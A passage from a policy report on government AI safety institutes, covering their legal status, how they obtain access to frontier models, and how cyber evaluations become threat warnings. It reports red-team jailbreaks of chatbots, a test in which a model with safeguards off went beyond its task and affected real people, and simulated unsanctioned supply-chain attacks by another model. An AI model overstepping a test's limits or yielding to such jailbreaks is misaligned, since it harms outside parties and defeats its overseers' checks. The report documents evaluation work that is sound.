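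South Korea's institute is part of a large public research institute for electronics and telecommunications, so it has engineers close by. More unusually, the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks. The act also requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and manage their risks and report the results to the minister. The ministry holds the authority and relies on the institute for expertise. Because the act permits an institute but does not require one, a hostile minister could let it decline, but would need the legislature's approval to give it a quite different purpose.

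### The case for having no powers

Governments that gave their institutes no regulatory powers did so partly to win developers' trust. Much of what an institute most needs to know, such as which safeguards failed in a company's own tests, never becomes public. An engineer can mention such a weakness to a fellow researcher but would have to ask the company's lawyers before telling a regulator. BSI evidently takes this concern seriously, since it has stated that DE-AISI will carry out neither regulation nor market surveillance.

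The evidence for this argument is mixed. Leading companies let the British institute test unreleased models although no law required it, so voluntary access is possible. But Britain never passed such a law, so this doesn't prove that one would have driven them away. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Burnham then faced questions about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the newspaper was right, even a company publicly committed to safety testing could withhold the model Britain's testers most needed to see.

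Hiring is another reason to keep enforcement powers away from an institute that tests models. Researchers who could work for an AI company may accept less money to test its models for the state, but few of them want a job issuing enforcement notices. Britain's faster recruitment in 2023 is some evidence for its design over the EU AI Office's, though the Commission's recruitment rules might explain the difference just as well as the office's powers.

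An institute without powers can also move faster. It can rewrite a test in the week a new model appears, while a regulator has to consult before it changes a rule and must expect companies to challenge it in court. Leung said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" kept her up at night. An institute narrows that gap in measurement but does not speed up the legislation that might follow.

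### Findings that bind nobody

Wählisch objects that exposing a risk does not remove it. The British institute can discover a dangerous ability in a model, but it cannot make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for another test. Its dependence on the company for access also gives it a reason to be lenient. The company can mention government testing in its report without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded, or whether the testers thought the response adequate. A reader may then believe that the state has approved the model. DSIT stated when it founded the institute that the institute certifies nothing as safe, but this does little to prevent the misunderstanding if the company's report omits it.

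By the autumn of 2026 the objection had become part of British politics. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, and described its path as delicate. Publicly backing regulation may lose the institute the goodwill of the companies that give it access, but staying silent makes it look like their partner.

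In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for a law that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto but has not yet passed, which would introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie concedes that in 2024 the case for it rested heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, but argues that AI now has those capabilities. As reasons to pass the law, Ritchie cites the thousands of previously unknown security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had uncovered and the chancellor's warning to banks to prepare for a major security event.

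The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a state can regulate AI developers without making its institute a regulator. It can leave testing with one body and give another the power to act against developers, as South Korea has done. Germany has a similar arrangement, since the EU AI Office can act against a developer even though DE-AISI cannot. Britain has only the testing body, so calling an institute "non-regulatory" means something different there than in Germany.

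Germany still needs a rule for passing on DE-AISI's findings. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction once the institute finds a serious threat, when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office would have to become involved, and when the public should be told. He warns that without a formal route, the institute could produce impressive research that has no practical effect.

Such a route would somewhat reduce developers' trust in the institute. Developers who expect its testers to report everything to the AI Office will treat them much as they treat the office. The government could limit the damage by settling in advance which findings the institute will refer, such as evidence that a model gives workable help with a biological weapon, and keeping the rest confidential. Companies would then know the terms before agreeing to a test. A company that feared the result could still decline, so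 somebody needs a legal right to test for the gravest risks. The case for voluntary cooperation is strongest for the large body of ordinary technical knowledge that companies lose little by sharing.

### The directors' letter to the prime minister

The British institute does have the prime minister's attention. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They warned that, unless something changed, AI might improve more quickly than people's means of supervising it and keeping it under control. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace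 human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted another passage, in which the directors found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduced the exchange. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles for talks among the G20 group of major economies, which Britain will chair in 2027: humans should keep control of AI at every level; developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside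 the companies; and governments should aim for the greatest public benefit. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) made human control the core principle.

The letter gave the directors' judgement. The two passages that Burnham read contained no new test results, and both stressed the directors' uncertainty. The letter is still good evidence about the institute's position. Two officials in a body that ministers can reorganise at will told the prime minister something unwelcome about a technology his government wants to promote, and he made it public within a day. A more independent agency might well have waited longer for a hearing. But Burnham chose to publish the letter, where another prime minister could have kept it private, and it did not require any developer to change anything.

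The MP Liam Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would follow the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were saying intervention was needed. If Burnham makes independent verification law, the verifier will need a right of entry, which the institute lacks today. Parliament could give that right to the institute, which would then lose the non-regulatory status it has had since 2023, or to a new inspectorate, which would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists.

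## How institutes get access to AI models

An institute with no right to access a developer's models can test only what the developer offers to everyone or agrees to show it. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who could see the most capable American models. Even the British institute, which probably had the best access outside the United States, reportedly lost part of that access for several weeks.

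### Five routes to a model

| Route | What an institute can learn | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released product behaves and how well its safeguards hold | The developer, or its government |
| Open weights | Almost anything about the model itself, including what it does without safeguards | Nobody |
| Restricted-access programme | What a powerful model can do with some safeguards lifted | The developer, and in practice the US government |
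| Pre-deployment access | What a model can do before customers or attackers have it | The developer, and in practice the US government |
| Internal information | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what went wrong | The developer, unless a law compels disclosure |

An institute can test a model through its public product for little more than the price of a subscription, but the product may hide the abilities the institute most wants to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the product passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone who tested Fable 5 by asking for a working exploit was therefore probably measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

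Public access is better suited to testing the safeguards themselves. The British institute's red team sent one AI system thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The Star reported in May that the team also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A developer may close an ordinary customer's account if it notices this kind of testing, so permission helps even here.

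Testers in a restricted-access programme avoid the rerouting. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*, Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for a limited group of cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software, in collaboration with the US government. A tester in the programme can measure the model's actual hacking ability, but gets access no earlier than the other members.

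Open weights allow some of the deepest tests. A team that has them can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and examine its internal workings, all on a machine with no internet connection, so the developer never sees the test questions. Few companies would give outsiders that much freedom with a closed model. But testers can only study the models that developers choose to publish this way, and those are rarely the most capable.

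Pre-deployment access gives a government time to respond to what testers find. If they find a dangerous capability, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, and ministers can warn banks and hospitals before attackers can use the model.

Institutes can also negotiate access to model versions that ordinary customers don't get. The British institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time.

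The institute could see what Mythos 5 had done, but a company that knows how it trained a model is better placed to explain why. On 23 October Anthropic published its own investigation of the behaviour alongside an independent report from the institute. Internal information such as training records, the company's own failed tests and logs of how its staff use unreleased models helps with such questions. It may also be the only way to learn about a model that a company uses in-house and does not plan to sell. Companies guard this information closely and may redact the evidence of even an evaluator they let in, as Byrne reminded Burnham.

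### What a voluntary agreement contains

Institutes get most pre-deployment access through memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of intent that a court would not normally enforce. The American centre signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. By May 2026 it had renegotiated both and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Narayan told the journalist Paul Sandle this summer that Britain's AI Security Institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model. The institute has a separate memorandum with Google DeepMind for joint research.

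Neither government publishes much detail, but the basic exchange is clear. The developer gives the institute an account or a special version of the model, usually days or weeks before release, and makes engineers available to answer questions. In return, the institute tests the model for free and tells the developer what it found. The institute can also draw on classified knowledge that a company cannot easily buy. The developer can mention the government testing when it releases the model, which has some value with customers and politicians.

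Confidentiality protects the developer's trade secrets and release plans, but it also makes the arrangement hard to check. In January 2026 an MP noted that the institute had tested Google's Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it equivalent access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under that policy, Parliament can't tell that a company has stopped cooperating unless the company or a newspaper reveals it.

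The agreements do leave Britain's AI Security Institute free to publish some unwelcome findings. It reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their victims through software they already trust. The institute published both reports after the models were released. Outsiders cannot know how many other findings it withheld, or whether a company asked it to.

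### What the EU can demand

In the EU, giving access to a general-purpose model is no longer entirely voluntary for developers. The AI Act's duties for developers of such models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before evaluating its model. To carry out the evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. British and American testers have no comparable recourse when a company refuses them access.

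The power, however, covers only models that a developer places on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a model offered only to American organisations. Developers must have their documentation ready when they release a model, but the Act gives the AI Office no general right to run its own tests before release. Only the Commission, through the AI Office, can use the power, so neither the EU's cybersecurity agency nor a national institute can use it to get a model for its own work.

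### The US block on Mythos 5

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

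The government said it was protecting technologies essential to national security. It believed that adversaries could exploit a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and particularly feared that military intelligence users in China or Russia would misuse such models. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a disagreement over the supposed flaw. Online services struggle to apply a ban by nationality because companies rarely know their users' citizenship, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

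Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government later lifted the remaining restrictions. Until then, allied governments' testers apparently could not use the model because they were foreign nationals, even though American companies on the list could.

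OpenAI avoided a formal order by limiting its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose details it shared with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The White House and the press then gave different accounts of who decided access. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House insisted that participation was voluntary (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*), and an official told Quartz (2026) that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may be true in law, but a company that had just watched a competitor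 switch off its best products had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

### ENISA's three-month wait

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September. Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had been using the model since June. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that ENISA was testing it. Mythos 5.1 had been released nine days earlier, but ENISA still did not have access to it.

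Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The June block probably explains part of the delay, though neither side appears to have said so. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, released only a week before. So the US government was not keeping every new American model from Europeans then, and the difference between the two companies may have resulted from their separate negotiations.

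The AI Office's enforcement powers had taken effect five weeks earlier, but accounts of the deal mention only negotiation. The powers may have influenced Anthropic's decision even if no one invoked them, because a developer with customers across Europe has reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission. The episode is still weak evidence that legal powers help secure access, since an agency without them obtained the model by asking, after a three-month wait.

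### Britain and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. A week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld the model from the British institute, although similar American organisations had access to it. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, summarised the report and the fear it raised of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

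Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

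On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, "because they're American companies". The request also raised doubts about Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

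Some later accounts overstate how certain it is that the White House was responsible for the Mythos 5.1 decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to an American order in September. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, and the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week. The American official said that US-first review had been policy for every new frontier model, which would be consistent with the British test if American testers had already finished with Astra. Anthropic's own wording also suggests that the government had a say in who got Mythos 5.1. The company was most likely following the US government's wishes, but it is unknown whether it had received a specific request by 1 September.

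The dispute ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news but noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately commented. Companies may therefore share unreleased models with Britain again, but they are not required to.

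There have been signs of normal cooperation since then. Anthropic and the institute published their paired reports on Mythos 5 less than two weeks later, and by the end of November the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range. It is still unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1, or how early it now gets access to new models.

### What decides access

Britain was excluded despite its close alliance with the United States. The alliance may have helped it recover, since the British minister could get US officials to listen and the request ended within about three weeks of becoming public. A country with less influence in Washington might have waited much longer, or never learned why a company had stopped replying. For access to American models, the US government's attitude now seems to matter more than anything an institute does itself.

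An institute's technical skill matters most to the companies. A tester who finds a weakness within hours, before criminals do, saves the developer trouble, which is probably the main reason companies began sharing models with Britain. Skill doesn't help when the obstacle is political; the institute was no less skilled in September than in August.

A developer also has to trust that nobody will steal or misuse a model while an institute has it. Officials with security clearance can discuss classified threats with American counterparts, and Washington can more easily accept them as users of a restricted model. The institute's computers have to be secure as well. After the Mythos 5 incident, Britain's AI Security Institute stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests. On 1 October it published an account of its new security measures and "the work that remains". Bloomberg calls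 it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If it still had security work to do, a small team on rented servers would have trouble persuading a developer to hand over a model that has no safeguards.

A large market gives a government bargaining power. It also makes the EU's legal powers effective, because a developer would lose a great deal by leaving a market of about 450 million people. If a country of three million copied the AI Act word for word, a company that disliked its demands might stop selling there. Even so, the EU's market size did not get ENISA access to the newest version of Mythos.

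### What a state without special access can test

A state that lacks all these advantages can still do useful work through public accounts. Its testers could check whether a chatbot that refuses to write a bank scam in English also refuses in Amharic or Quechua, or whether it gives safe medical advice in a local language. Foreign institutes have little reason to run these tests for it. The work needs a few people who know the language and the common local frauds, and much of it can be done without special computing power.

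However, public access is less dependable than it looks. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, testers lost access whether they were in Nairobi or New York. If the company had been able to sort its users by nationality, American testers could have kept their access.

Such a state could also turn to Chinese models, which American controls on closed models do not cover. According to NIST, the British and American institutes published their joint hacking assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 after its release on 16 July and before 27 July, the date by which the company planned to publish the weights. The model was already on sale, so the institutes presumably needed no special help from Washington to reach it, and a smaller state with a suitable test could have tried the same.

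Once a model's weights are published, a state can keep a copy and test it for as long as it likes. The security review that the White House was finalising in August covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it does not restrict access to American open-weight models either. The main practical limit is computing power. The largest open models need a server with several expensive AI chips, though a state can rent one for a few weeks rather than buy one. The state also needs somebody who can build a hacking test and interpret the result, and people with those skills are harder to hire than a server is to rent.

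For some purposes, open-weight models are the right models to test. A criminal gang that wants a model without safeguards, and without a company watching its account, will probably use one. A state that knows what the best open models can do therefore knows a good deal about the attacks it is likely to face soon. It learns much less about attackers who bypass a closed model's safeguards, or a foreign intelligence service with a stronger model of its own.

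Open models also trail closed ones by some months, during which a state without special access has to rely on what developers and other governments choose to tell it. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measurements of this gap do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in hacking skill seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

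## How testing and monitoring produce a threat warning

On 8 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that anyone could now download a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, that hacked about as well as Claude Mythos 5. The US government had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June. The warning, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), updated a July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which explained AISI's method. Together, the two posts cover most of the steps in turning a general worry about hackers into a date that a hospital can plan around.

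### Choosing the threat and building a test

An institute cannot test for every harm, so officials and researchers must first agree on which matter most. They need to know what attackers currently find difficult, where models are improving, and what the state could do with a few months' notice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked hacking since 2023. It also asks the narrower question of how long it takes for a hacking skill found in a closed model to appear in an open-weight model that criminals can download. AISI noted in 2024 that state testers can also use national security information. For instance, if intelligence suggests that a criminal group gets into networks easily but struggles to move through them, testers can concentrate on the skill the group lacks.

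Security specialists then turn the threat into tasks that a computer can score. For the July study, AISI used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking weak cryptography, and graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight for experts with more than ten.

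AISI also used its cyber ranges, which test whether a model can sustain a long attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Building tests like these takes far longer than running them. AISI reported in 2024 that its test suites, which also covered biology, chemistry and other subjects, had taken "thousands of hours" of staff time.

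### Comparing models with people

A minister can't tell whether a model's score of 60 per cent is worrying without a human comparison. For hacking, AISI mostly asks experts to estimate how long each task would take a person. This is easier than testing people, but the estimates could be wrong. For biology and chemistry, AISI had people with PhDs or similar experience answer the same questions as the models. They scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 summary of two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024.

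A model can beat experts in an exam and still be of little help to an amateur. To measure that help directly, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group that had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio of odds would mean that about a third of the other group did. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory. An institute can't repeat such studies for every new model because they need volunteers, biologists to grade the answers and, for a few protocols, a laboratory to check the grading.

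### Running the tests

Once the tests exist, engineers have to give the model tools, isolate it from other systems and decide how long it may work. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.) Each model usually had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus cost about $850, which is very little compared with the salaries of the people who built the range.

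For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre, then called CAISI, downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers with some of the most powerful AI chips available. It first repeated two of the developer's own benchmark tests to check that a setup mistake wasn't making the model look weaker than it was, and got the same results.

The main hacking test in the American assessment was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building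 tasks that were not framed as openly malicious, so testing only the first set would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were.

Even careful testing may underestimate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A failed test proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a longer attempt or better tools. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an example from the private group Lyptus Research. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and this rose to 10.5 hours with ten million.

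### Turning scores into a lag

Statisticians then have to turn hundreds of scores into something a minister can use. AISI does this by finding the earlier closed model that performed most like the open model and counting the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

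CAISI uses a more formal method, item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare exam students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so CAISI can compare models tested on partly different tasks. On its published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better will solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

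How far a model lags depends on the subject. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier at hacking, but overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported an eight-month gap for DeepSeek's model across all subjects, while AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks.

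| Evaluator | Open model | Subject | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | 8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
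| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, on three new ranges | 4–5 months |

Three evaluators with different tests put the hacking lag in 2026 at between four and seven months, which is good evidence that the lag is about that long. The evidence that it has narrowed since 2025 is weaker, because AISI has not published the 2025 tests in the same detail. AISI also has more confidence in its short tasks than in its ranges, because it has fewer ranges. And when a model gets stuck halfway through a range, the testers can't easily tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

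Small samples add to the uncertainty. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. By the usual statistical standard, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Based on that run, an institution can fairly warn that the attack is possible, but it cannot say how often the attack would work.

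The December results have the same weakness. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a small corporate range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These results support AISI's use of "comparably", but they don't show that Kimi is better.

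### Briefing ministers and publishing

Different people need the institute's finding in different forms. Ministers want to know how serious the threat is, when it will arrive and what they could do about it. The NCSC needs to know which steps of an attack the models can perform, so that it can tell organisations what to fix first. Briefing them requires staff who understand the tests, can explain the uncertainties in plain language and have clearance to discuss secret material.

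Most of this work happens in private. When AISI published its first Trends Report after two years of testing, it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had previously shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. In the report, AISI withheld the details of high-risk tasks and described general trends instead of ranking developers. Withholding this information protects the tests and the companies' goodwill, but it leaves a bank or a foreign government unable to check whether one model deserves more concern than another.

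Findings sometimes become public before the full study is published. On 4 June 2026, more than a month before AISI published its July results, the AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading models. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that financial regulators were then seeking more information about frontier models. Getting an early estimate was probably more useful to them than waiting another month for the full study.

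Publishing also lets outsiders correct exaggeration. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* appeared after the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI was speeding up attacks. It argued that freely available models had already closed the gap enough to be extremely useful to attackers. These models were useful, but a large gap remained in July. According to NIST, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported overall scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and 76.2 per cent for the leading American models.

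### From a lag to a planning horizon

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use it to fix their systems, with help from the best closed models, before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards. But they don't get the whole lag, because testing the closed model and passing on the warning also take time:

*Time to prepare = lag − time to test and brief − time to turn the finding into advice*

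Suppose a new closed model can break into a common kind of hospital network. The institute needs three weeks after the model's release to test it and brief the NCSC, which needs another two to write advice and get it to hospitals. A lag of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks, so the hospitals have 12 to 25 weeks left. If a hospital needs 17 weeks to replace an exposed system, it finishes eight weeks early at best and five weeks late at worst.

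With the 2025 lag of six to ten months, the same hospital would have had 21 to 38 weeks and would have finished in time either way. The narrower gap therefore matters most to organisations that are slow to buy and replace equipment. If the institute could complete its tests before the model's release, the hospital would gain three weeks. That would not be quite enough in the worst case, so the hospital would also need to start work before the advice was final.

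The December result is a rough check on this reasoning, though one success doesn't prove the method. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, so the July estimate of the lag implied that an open equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so a hospital that had planned for the short end of the range would have been right.

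Defenders can now make the same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September and has beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could beat it. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model could reach Astra's level between January and April 2027. According to Martin, the NCSC also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier sometime in 2027.

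Defenders can end up worse off even if the lag stays the same, because both groups of models keep improving. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run. The new ranges have stronger defences than the old ones, but still no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The results are therefore a much closer guide to the risk for a small firm with nobody watching its network than for a well-defended company, though they give that company a reason to check its monitoring.

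### Signs from the real world

Tests show what an attacker could do with a model, but to learn whether anyone is doing it, an institute needs reports from people who see attacks. AI companies are one source, because they can see what customers ask their closed models to do. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed what *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* calls the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run by AI. The attackers divided complex attacks into smaller tasks and used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

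A company has no record of how criminals use an open-weight model on their own computers. As these models improve, attackers can switch to them and disappear from company reports. An official who sees only those reports could then mistake the switch for a fall in misuse.

CSIRTs see attacks from the victims' side, so they learn which flaw an attacker used, how quickly the attack moved and how many organisations it reached, whichever model was involved. They often can't prove that AI was involved. When Burnham told Parliament that reports of AI-assisted attacks had jumped in November, he was describing what organisations had told the NCSC. Some of the increase may have come from victims who had become more alert to AI, or who blamed it for an ordinary attack.

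Police hear about fraud and extortion that never reach a CSIRT, although many victims don't report them. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to obtain a model and what they want it for. Under its mandate, published by NIST, the American centre is to work with the intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security on evaluations, but the evaluations it leads itself are unclassified. Someone with access to both the intelligence and the evaluation results therefore has to combine them. An institute can gather some evidence of its own. AISI has studied 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what people use agents for, and has developed a way to measure how much models can help with fraud and cybercrime.

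An institute is most useful when test results and field reports differ. If a model can carry out an attack in tests but no CSIRT has seen one, defenders have time to prepare. If a CSIRT sees attacks that seemed impossible in testing, the testers have probably missed something. The 2025 espionage campaign is a plausible example of the second case. The best models could then complete hacking tasks that take an expert a little over an hour, so testers who studied a model working alone might have concluded that a large campaign was beyond it. But the attackers gave Claude smaller pieces of the work and did the rest themselves. Testers who know about such a campaign can add tests in which a person and a model work together.

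If testing and monitoring agree, officials can act with more confidence. A CSIRT that suspects AI was used in a series of attacks can ask the institute whether any available model could have carried them out, and at what cost. AISI's December warning, which set test results beside the NCSC's forecast for 2027, is the clearest public example of the two bodies combining their knowledge. They do not publish how often they compare individual attacks with test results, so it is hard to judge how well this works in practice.

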